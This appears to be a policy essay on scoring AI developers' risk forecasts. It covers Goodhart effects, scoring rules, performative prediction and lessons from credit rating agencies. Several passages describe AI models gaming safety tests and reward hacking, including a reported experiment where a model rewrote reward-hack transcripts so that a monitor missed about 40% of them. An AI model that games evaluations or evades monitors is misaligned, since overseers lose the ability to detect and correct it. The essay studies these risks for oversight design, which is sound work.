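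Some forecasts shouldn't be public at first. Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public report to keep them out of search results and AI training data. A misaligned model or a dishonest employee could learn where to act from a published forecast that monitors will catch 90% of sabotage in one system and 5% in another. The developer could give those numbers to the resolver in advance, publish only the names of the steps, and release the forecasts and scores after fixing the weaknesses.

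## How scoring precursors invites gaming them

The last premise in the case for precursor scoring is that precursors remain as good a sign of danger once scores depend on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave a general reason to doubt this in 1975, when he warned in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

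### Four ways a precursor can stop working

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. The simplest, called regressional, needs no dishonesty. Every measure contains some noise, so whoever scores best is probably lucky as well as good. Suppose developers' true rates of serious incidents average 20 a year, with a standard deviation of three, and yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. If one developer has only 10 incidents in a year, the best estimate of its true rate is about 17. A regulator that took the count at face value would think the developer's rate was half the average.

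In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the usual range no longer holds at the extremes. Among today's models, those that trigger fewer monitoring alerts are probably better behaved. But a model that triggered none in a million tasks might be exceptionally well behaved, or it might have learned what triggers alerts.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between precursors and catastrophic risk. All four known intrusions by Claude models happened during hacking tests. If a regulator banned those tests, there would probably be fewer intrusions, but the models would be just as able and willing to break into systems.

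In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals manipulates the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. A developer that earned credit for each account it banned for misuse could similarly make it easy for banned users to return and ban them again.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two forms of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, and in the strong form, it damages the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the form depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. Nobody knows how often that happens for any AI precursor, so a regulator can't tell in advance which form to expect.

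### Three ways to lower a count

Suppose a regulator scores a developer on whether its agents break into outside systems. The developer could reduce the underlying risk by training its agents to respect limits and containing them better. It could instead make a surface fix, such as blocking the route its agents used last time, which lowers the count without lowering the risk of catastrophe. Or it could change what gets counted, for example by searching fewer transcripts or reading the definition of a break-in more narrowly. Weak detection and the developer's discretion over its own tests make this easier.

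A surface fix is harder to object to than a change in how incidents are counted, because it does make the scored event less likely. The developer can forecast that event honestly and accurately, and an audit of the incident records would find nothing wrong.

### Why accurate forecasters prefer predictable events

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* quotes a 1956 paper on scoring rules, which explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event. AI developers clearly can influence the events they forecast, so the assumption doesn't hold for them.

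As shown earlier, an honest developer that puts the probability at q expects a Brier loss of q(1 − q). The slope of this loss is 1 − 2q, so it peaks at 0.25 when q is 50% and falls to zero when the event is impossible or certain. A developer with no influence over the event can't expect a lower loss than this. One with influence can lower its expected loss by making the event less likely when q is below 50%, or more likely when q is above 50%.

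If there is a 70% chance of a break-in, an honest developer expects a loss of 0.21. Raising the chance to 90% would cut the expected loss to 0.09. Halving the chance to 35% would increase the expected loss to about 0.23, so the developer would expect a worse score for making its agents much safer.

The incentive to influence forecast events matters more when those events do the developer little harm. A developer is unlikely to arrange a serious break-in to improve its Brier score, because the legal and commercial damage would far outweigh the benefit. But a company that gave an 80% chance that a model would cross a capability threshold by the end of the year could run one more round of tests on 30 December. It could also postpone a modest safety improvement that would make a common type of incident harder to predict.

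Choosing a different proper rule doesn't solve the problem. For any fixed report, the expected loss plotted against q is a straight line. An honest forecaster always gets the lowest of these lines, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can only bend downwards. Under a strictly proper rule that edge bends everywhere, so the loss is smallest at one end of q's range, and the forecaster can't be indifferent to whether the event happens.

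A regulator can at least make sure that the developer never gains from causing the event, by adding a fixed charge, c, whenever it happens. The charge doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still minimizes the developer's expected loss. That loss becomes q(1 − q) + cq, with a slope of 1 + c − 2q. If c is at least 1, the slope is never negative, and the developer always gains by making the event less likely.

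Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, characterise all the proper scoring rules with this kind of protection. They were concerned that in prediction markets, a bet on a terrorist attack could encourage one, and a bet on whether a company will release a product on time could encourage sabotage. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly conclude that experts who advise on a project shouldn't be able to profit from its failure.

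Shi and colleagues find that, in the worst case, the cost of a protected mechanism relative to an unprotected one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. The fixed charge suggests why, since each of five developers needs its own charge if any of them could cause an event that they all forecast. The charge also gives developers more reason to lower the count. When q is close to zero, a charge of 1 doubles the reward for reducing q further, and the reward is the same for a real improvement, a surface fix or a concealed incident.

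### A cheap fix with the same score

Suppose a developer pays $100 million times its Brier score, and there is a 30% chance of a break-in this year. As in an earlier example, the chance of catastrophe is 1% in a year with a break-in and 0.01% in a year without one, so it is about 0.31% overall.

The developer could spend $10 million on retraining and containing all its agents, or $500,000 on a network filter for its hacking tests, where most break-ins begin. Either would cut the chance of a break-in to 5%. But if a catastrophe would come from agents elsewhere in the company, the filter wouldn't make it less likely.

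| | No change | Real fix | Surface fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix | – | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Chance of a break-in | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected penalty with an honest forecast | $21 million | $4.75 million | $4.75 million |
| Net gain to the developer | – | $6.25 million | $15.75 million |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.31% | 0.06% | 0.31% |

Both fixes earn back their cost, but the surface fix leaves the developer $9.5 million better off than the real fix. The developer would choose the real fix only if it valued the extra safety at more than that.

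The surface fix also makes the precursor a much worse sign of danger, even if nobody lies. If the chance of catastrophe after a break-in is still 1%, the chance in a year without a break-in must have risen from 0.01% to about 0.27%, because the total risk hasn't changed. A regulator that kept using the old figures would conclude that the risk had fallen fivefold.

### When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

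A forecast can also directly influence the event it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The forecast partly determines whether readers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run that results from publishing them. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a newspaper choosing between those two on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the one that makes a run less likely.

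The best-scoring forecast often isn't honest. Suppose publicity attracts attackers, so that every ten percentage points in a developer's published forecast add two points to the true chance of an attack. If the developer publishes 30%, the true chance is 30%. But it would get a better expected score by publishing about 23%, which makes the true chance about 29%. Understating the risk makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but the expected score still improves because the outcome is more predictable.

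Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes after making it. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such rules have very uneven stakes, such as millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, such as a count of incidents, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

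Sealing forecasts until the events resolve would prevent publicity from changing the outcome, but a developer could still act on its own forecast. The network filter in the earlier example would work just as well if the forecasts were sealed.

### Texas City and English emergency departments

Before the Texas City explosion, BP took false confidence from falling injury rates, which shows the danger of relying on a measure that is easy to improve. The panel that reviewed the company's refineries, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls and cuts) from process safety (preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can destroy a plant). CBS News reported the panel's conclusion that BP had emphasised personal safety and neglected process safety. In its full report, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel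 (2007) added that time without a major accident doesn't necessarily mean all is well, and can make people complacent.

The US Chemical Safety Board's investigators agreed that managers had paid very little attention to process safety. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the board wanted senior executives to monitor both leading indicators, such as overdue equipment checks, and lagging ones, such as leaks. The board also found that government inspectors concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare disasters.

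Texas City is weaker evidence of gaming than people sometimes suggest, because the panel credited BP with real improvements in personal safety and didn't accuse it of faking them. The case shows that an organisation can reduce the hazard it measures and be falsely reassured about a different one. Even if AI developers never tried to manipulate a count, they could make the same mistake by reducing break-ins, which are scored, and assuming that the risk of sabotage, which isn't scored, had fallen too.

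English hospitals provide a clearer example of people responding to a target. From 2004, emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours, and departures bunched just before the deadline. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used this bunching to estimate the target's effects. They estimated that the target cut the affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes, but doctors also admitted more patients to hospital wards, which ended the measured wait. Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%, probably because of the shorter waits, even though the extra admissions look like gaming.

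A target can therefore distort behaviour and still do good. The researchers could tell because they had records of who died. A regulator that scored AI precursors would have no equivalent records for catastrophes, so it couldn't check whether a fall in the precursor count had made anyone safer.

### Training a model to pass

AI developers can make surface fixes to the models themselves. Suppose a published safety test contains 100 requests for dangerous help, and a model complies with 20 of them. The developer trains it to refuse those 20 and close paraphrases, and the next version complies with only two. On 100 undisclosed requests of the same kind, the old version also complied with 20, but the new one complies with 16, so most of the improvement was specific to the published test.

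If developers reward a model whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong, they reinforce both good behaviour and any bad behaviour the monitor misses. The number of alerts may then fall while the remaining misconduct becomes harder to find, which would be a strong Goodhart effect.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its Mythos Preview model, has a section on this risk. The company uses "Goodharting" to mean that a model learns to do well on a safety evaluation in a narrow way that doesn't reflect its behaviour elsewhere. Training directly on the evaluation is the obvious cause. Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting training and rerunning the evaluation could have a similar effect.

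One Anthropic experiment suggests that repeated feedback helps a model evade a monitor. Anthropic started with transcripts of reward hacks, which are tricks for getting a high mark in training without doing the task properly. Its monitor reliably caught all of them. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite the transcripts so that the monitor would be less likely to notice the hacks. With one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to treat it as a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor, but a developer that lost money for each alert would have more reason to do so.

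Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by keeping its main monitoring separate from training. When staff find a fault through monitoring, they build a small evaluation that recreates it and use that to develop a fix. They train the model on a third set of data. Anthropic has also left some known faults alone, including a tendency towards whistleblowing, because it hasn't yet investigated the causes well enough for what it considers a principled fix.

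Precursor scoring would penalise that restraint. If a developer left a fault alone while investigating its cause, the fault would keep adding to the count, whereas a surface fix could remove it within weeks. The separation isn't perfect even now. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, an error exposed the model's written reasoning to the code that awarded marks. Anthropic thinks this may have affected the model's ability to reason without revealing it or to keep secrets. It still judges the overall risk of Goodharting to be low, but it reached that judgement when no regulator was scoring the results.

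### Scoring accuracy without rewarding low counts

The most direct defence is to remove q(1 − q) from the score. "Conditional Forecasts" shows how to do this when the same kind of event has several chances to happen. If a developer forecasts a probability f for each of n similar periods, and the event happens in a share p̂ of them, its score is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term estimates how much of the first is due to luck. On average, the score equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. An honest developer therefore expects a score of zero whether break-ins are rare, common or certain, and it can't improve its expected score by changing how often they happen.

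The drawback of this method is that its results are noisy. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 30% in each of 12 independent months and the developer forecasts 20%. Its expected loss is 0.01, but luck typically moves the result by more than 0.03. The method also needs conditions to stay the same for all 12 months, and a developer may replace its model twice in that time. It can't score an event that has only one chance to happen.

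Comparing a developer with outsiders who forecast the same event also cancels out q(1 − q), which appears in both expected losses, but the developer can still gain by changing the chance of the event. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that this kind of competition stops forecasters from steering a decision maker towards predictable actions, but an AI developer can also act on its own. If outsiders forecast a 30% chance of a break-in and the developer honestly forecasts the true chance, q, it expects to beat them by (0.3 − q)². Preventing the break-in would give it an advantage of 0.09, while secretly making sure that it happened would give it 0.49. The outsiders' scores are useful information for a regulator, but paying a developer for beating them could reward it for causing a break-in that they thought unlikely.

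A regulator could also treat a count as a minimum standard, so that a developer gains nothing by reducing it past a set level. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests limits of this kind but cites a warning from aviation, where regulators capped flight crews' hours and airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A developer allowed three serious incidents a year might stop paying for improvements once it expected three.

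All these methods also give developers little or no reward for improving safety. The regulator would need separate fines or liability rules to encourage that, and those would restore the pressure to make counts look low.

### Undisclosed and rotating precursors

Hiding which precursors matter would keep developers from gaming them, but also from forecasting them. A compromise is to ask for many forecasts and choose at random, after the deadline, which ones to score. The choice doesn't depend on the forecasts, so forecasting honestly is still a developer's best strategy.

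Suppose the developer in the earlier example forecasts 40 precursors, each with a 30% chance, and pays $100 million times its average Brier score on eight that the regulator draws. A $500,000 surface fix for one precursor now saves about $406,000 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. Fixing all 40 that way would cost $20 million and save $16.25 million. A real fix that cost $10 million and reduced the chance of each precursor to 5% would still save $16.25 million, so the developer would choose it.

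This works only if a surface fix affects few of the precursors and a real fix affects many. If all 40 precursors depended on the same network filter, they would offer no protection against gaming. The regulator would also have to write 40 good questions, and a developer could fairly complain that an unlucky draw had determined its penalty. Manheim notes that random and secret measures can both seem unfair, and that secret measures become less secret as people work out what earns a reward.

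Replacing the scored precursors every year would give developers less time to adapt, but it would also discard much of the record. If five developers each expect an incident once a year, detecting a twofold understatement of its rate takes nearly two years, so annual rotation would end the test before it had enough data.

A regulator could instead keep the scored precursors fixed and use hidden ones as a check. In the example of the 100 dangerous requests, the gap between two failures on the published test and 16 on the hidden one would expose the surface fix. Each hidden test may work only once, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can read the questions in its logs. Somebody would have to keep writing new tests of equal difficulty.

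### Auditing how a count fell

An auditor could also examine why a count had fallen. If break-ins dropped because agents had become more cautious, the agents should also be less likely to seize extra permissions or ignore instructions in tasks that nobody scores. If only break-ins had dropped, the auditor would look for a filter. The auditor could then switch the filter off in a sealed copy of the system and see whether the agents behaved as they did before the count fell.

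*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a mathematical model of forecasters who can influence events. Even with audits, strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in this model, though Chan constructs a simple class of rules that does. Audits therefore need consequences. In the example with the two fixes, suppose the regulator audits half of all developers and an audit recognises a surface fix half the time. The fine would have to exceed $38 million to make the real fix more attractive, far above California's $1 million maximum.

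A fine that large requires strong evidence, and the evidence will often be ambiguous. Blocking a route that attackers have used is ordinary good security, and a developer might do so while working on a deeper solution. Auditors would need access to models, logs and staff, and the expertise to recognise a superficial change in training. Few people outside the companies have that expertise. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would also have a reason to be lenient, the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies face.

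## What credit rating agencies' default statistics show

Credit rating agencies are probably the closest working precedent for precursor scoring. They judge how likely companies, governments and securities are to default, or fail to repay a debt as promised, and American law requires them to publish how those judgements turned out. Borrowers with the best ratings almost never default, so anyone checking those ratings has to rely mostly on milder events, such as downgrades.

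### What a rating claims and what agencies must disclose

S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AAA, its top rating, as an "extremely strong" capacity to meet financial commitments. The lower ratings are AA, A, BBB, BB, B and several grades that start with C. Investors call ratings of BBB and above investment grade and the rest speculative grade, or junk. Like Anthropic's "very low", AAA is defined without a probability. But the ratings imply that borrowers with lower ratings will default more often, which anyone can check.

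The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires agencies that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supply performance statistics over short, medium and long periods, which appear in Exhibit 1 of the registration form, Form NRSRO. Egan-Jones' *Exhibit 1 Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* (2025), from a small American agency, has one-, three- and ten-year tables for financial institutions, insurers and other companies. Each row covers the borrowers that began the period in one rating class and gives the percentages that kept their rating, moved to another class or defaulted.

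A separate rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*, covers individual ratings. Agencies must publish a free, machine-readable history of each rating, although they can delay publication by up to a year if the issuer (the borrower that sells the debt) paid for the rating and by up to two years otherwise. According to the SEC, investors can use these histories to evaluate the agencies' performance. With most new or changed ratings, agencies must also disclose who paid, the expected probability of default, and the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were wrong.

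### Reading the default table for 2024

S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) takes the ratings of 6,815 companies on 1 January 2024 and counts the defaults over the year. The last column of the table shows how many companies would have defaulted if each rating class had defaulted at its average rate since 1981.

| Rating on 1 January | Companies | Defaults in 2024 | Default rate | Average yearly rate since 1981 | Defaults at the average rate |
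|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| AA | 285 | 0 | 0% | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| A | 1,399 | 0 | 0% | 0.05% | 0.7 |
| BBB | 1,848 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.14% | 2.6 |
| BB | 1,190 | 2 | 0.17% | 0.56% | 6.7 |
| B | 1,744 | 30 | 1.72% | 2.93% | 51 |
| CCC/C | 342 | 97 | 28.36% | 26.12% | 89 |

The ratings ordered the companies well. The lowest class contained 5% of the companies and 75% of the defaults. S&P measures the ordering with the Gini ratio, which is 100% for a perfect ordering and zero for one no better than chance. The ratio for 2024 was 89.4%, which means that if you picked at random one company that defaulted and one that didn't, the one that defaulted would have had the lower rating about 95% of the time, counting ties as half.

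Differences in default rates between rating classes are harder to compare across agencies. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, reports a ten-year default rate for junk ratings nearly 18 times the rate for investment-grade ones, compared with about 11 times at S&P. The ratios may differ simply because the two agencies rate different borrowers.

Credit ratings can rank companies well by risk without giving a reliable probability of default. About 0.25% of B-rated companies defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. An investor choosing between two bonds can use the ranking alone, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a launch needs to know whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 5%.

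The long-run average default rate for companies S&P rates B is 2.93% a year. Used as a forecast, that rate implies 51 defaults in 2024, and there were 30. If companies defaulted independently, the chance of 30 or fewer would be about one in a thousand. But default rates rise and fall with the economy, and the yearly rate for this class has a standard deviation of 3.21 percentage points. With that much variation, one year of data on B-rated companies provides about as much information about the long-run rate as data on 28 independent companies would (0.0293 × 0.9707 / 0.0321²).

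S&P fixes the ratings on 1 January because it downgrades most companies before they default. Adler Group, a property company in Luxembourg, was at the bottom of investment grade three years before it defaulted in April 2023 and well into junk one year before. It therefore counts as an investment-grade default in the group that S&P has followed since January 2020, but as a junk default in the 2023 group. An agency that downgrades late looks more accurate in one-year tables than in longer ones, which count these defaults under the earlier, higher ratings.

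In 2024, 59% of defaults were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gives its creditors materially less than it promised. S&P has to judge whether an exchange meets that description. It also treats a company that emerges from default as a new one, so AMC Entertainment, the cinema chain, appears three times in the 2024 list. Even for defaults, the number of events depends partly on a counting rule.

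Some companies also drop out of the statistics because agencies stop rating them. By the end of 2024, S&P had stopped rating 14% of the CCC/C companies, not counting those that defaulted. About 15% of past defaults came from companies that no longer had a rating, and a year's default rate omits those whose ratings ended before 1 January. US rules partly address this by requiring agencies to give a reason for each withdrawal. Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Exhibit 1. Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* (2025) has separate columns for defaults, debts paid off and other withdrawals.

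### Downgrades as precursors for the top class

Since at least 1981, no company has defaulted in a year that it began with an AAA rating from S&P. With only seven such companies left, another year without a default would be very weak evidence that their default risk is low. Even if each had a 35% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, there would be a 5% chance that none of them did.

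Downgrades provide more evidence. In an average year, about 9.6% of AAA companies fell to a lower class, mostly to AA. An analyst can combine these moves with the default rates of the lower classes to estimate the chance that an AAA company defaults in its second year:

P(default in year 2) = Σ P(moves to class i in year 1) × P(class i defaults in a year).

For AA, the term is 8.92% × 0.02%, and for A it is 0.51% × 0.05%. Adding the terms for all the classes gives about 0.017%. The actual two-year default rate for AAA companies was 0.03%, which is close for such a rare event.

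However, almost 80% of that 0.017% comes from a single term, the 0.05% chance that a company falls from AAA to CCC/C within one year. Judging by S&P's regional tables, this figure represents two companies in 44 years, one American and one European. The formula also assumes that a company's next rating depends only on its current one. In S&P's data, companies tend to deteriorate faster as they approach default, so a recently downgraded company may be riskier than others with the same rating.

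A downgrade is also the agency's own decision, much like an AI developer's declaration that a model has crossed a threshold. An agency that wanted its ratings to look stable could delay downgrades. Defaults would eventually reveal the delays among companies rated B, but would take much longer to do so among those rated AAA.

### How the mortgage ratings of 2006 and 2007 failed

The agencies also rated securities that paid investors out of the repayments on thousands of home loans. A bank divided the income from a pool of loans into slices. The lowest slice absorbed the first losses, and the top slice lost money only if a large share of homeowners stopped paying. Banks then bundled slices of many such securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those in the same way. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's,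 one of the two largest agencies, rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. Over a few days in July 2007, they downgraded hundreds of securities backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit). On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. By 2010, the two agencies had cut many AAA ratings to junk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

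S&P's corporate ratings held up much better in the same crisis. The default rate for investment-grade companies reached 0.42% in 2008, its highest since at least 1981, but no AAA company defaulted, and lower-rated companies still defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. S&P's skill at rating companies had not carried over to mortgage securities. Because the agencies used the same letters for both, an investor could easily assume that an AAA mortgage security was as safe as AAA companies had long been. But the agencies had little data on high-risk mortgages, or on how any mortgages performed when house prices stopped rising.

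The ratings also depended on how many homeowners would default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top slice loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.08%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each loan has a 37% chance of default if they do and a 7% chance if they don't. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default overall, and in the nine years out of ten when prices don't fall, this pool would be hard to tell apart from the first. But its top slice has about a 10% chance of losing money, over 100 times as high.

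The agencies had a financial reason not to look too closely, because issuers paid for the ratings. The three largest agencies' combined yearly revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Internal emails showed that staff knew their ratings would not "hold" and that the agencies delayed tougher criteria, as National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS* recounts.

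Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation, because companies also pay for their own ratings. A manufacturer can't easily redesign itself to qualify for AAA, but a bank could make a surface fix by swapping loans and resizing slices until the top one just met an agency's standard. It could also take its next deal to a more lenient agency.

Publishing default statistics didn't stop any of this. Agencies collected their fees when a security was issued, while the losses came later and fell on investors. Rules for banks and insurers also relied on ratings, so ratings were in demand whether or not they were accurate. A poor record threatened an agency's reputation but carried no automatic penalty.

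### Whether disclosure or reputation improved accuracy

Evidence suggests that reputation does not reliably keep ratings accurate. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, won business from Moody's and S&P in the years before the crisis, the two incumbents' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. One explanation is that a good reputation is worth less when competitors can take the business anyway.

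In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act increased the agencies' legal liability and led to the disclosure rules for individual ratings. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law and found no sign that accuracy had improved. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the agencies had become more protective of their reputations, since critics are more likely to blame them for a missed default than for an unnecessary warning. AI developers might respond to heavy penalties in the same way, by overstating every precursor.

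Neither study isolates the effect of publishing default tables, which agencies already did before the law required it. Since 2009, no company that began a year with an S&P rating of A or higher has defaulted in that year, and S&P's Gini ratio for 2024 was above the long-run average of 82.9%. The higher ratio may partly reflect easier cases, because many of the companies that enter S&P's record with a rating of CCC+ or lower have defaulted before, and a company that has just defaulted is easy to rank near the bottom.

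The Senate investigators wanted the SEC to rank agencies by accuracy (Insurance Journal, 2011). A ranking would have made the statistics matter more, but it could also have encouraged agencies to make bold bets, which rankings reward. Congress did let the SEC suspend an agency from rating a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate them with integrity. In deciding this, the SEC must consider whether the agency's ratings have been inaccurate over a sustained period. But issuers still choose and pay most agencies.

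### How AI developers compare

| | Credit rating agencies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 6,815 companies at S&P in January 2024 | A handful of leading developers, with a few serious incidents a year |
| Who resolves the forecast | Courts and creditors establish most bankruptcies and missed payments; the agency judges distressed exchanges | Usually the developer, which holds the logs and runs the tests |
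| Clarity of the event | High for a missed payment, lower for an exchange | Fair for a break-in, poor for a near miss or a vague threshold |
| Who pays | Usually the company that wants the rating | The developer, which profits if its own forecast is reassuring |
| Whether the forecaster can cause the event | Sometimes, because a downgrade can make borrowing more expensive | Yes, because the developer trains, tests and releases the model |

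The difference in sample size is the hardest to overcome. Five developers would need 1,363 years to provide as many developer-years of data as S&P gets company-years in one year. Developers also have a more direct conflict of interest than the agencies, because a generous rating would benefit the developer itself rather than a customer. Investors can often compare several agencies' ratings of the same company, but few outsiders know enough about an unreleased model to offer a second opinion.

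Investors can also protect themselves against an inaccurate rating by holding many different bonds. At S&P's average rates, a fund holding BBB bonds from 500 companies would expect fewer than one default a year and could absorb the loss. Nobody can spread the risk of a pandemic that way, so a regulator relying on a developer's "very low" risk estimate has much less room for error than an investor relying on a BBB rating.

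Several of the bookkeeping rules would still work for AI. A regulator could fix each developer's forecasts on 1 January and score them over one, three and ten years, even if the developer later revised them. That would show whether the developer had raised its forecasts only when trouble was already obvious. The regulator could also require developers to list every question they withdrew and why, so that retired thresholds stayed on the record.

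The mortgage ratings are a good reason to keep a separate record for each danger. American agencies already report separately on companies, governments and mortgage securities. If none of a developer's forecasts about biological weapons has resolved, its record on them should be left blank, even if its record on cyber incidents is excellent, and not filled in with an average of its scores on other dangers.

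The rule about the five most important assumptions may be the most useful one to copy because it can be applied before any defaults occur. For a mortgage security, the list should have included the assumption that house prices wouldn't fall everywhere at once. For Anthropic's misalignment rating, it would include the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A regulator that saw how much the rating depended on that claim would know to investigate it before the launch.
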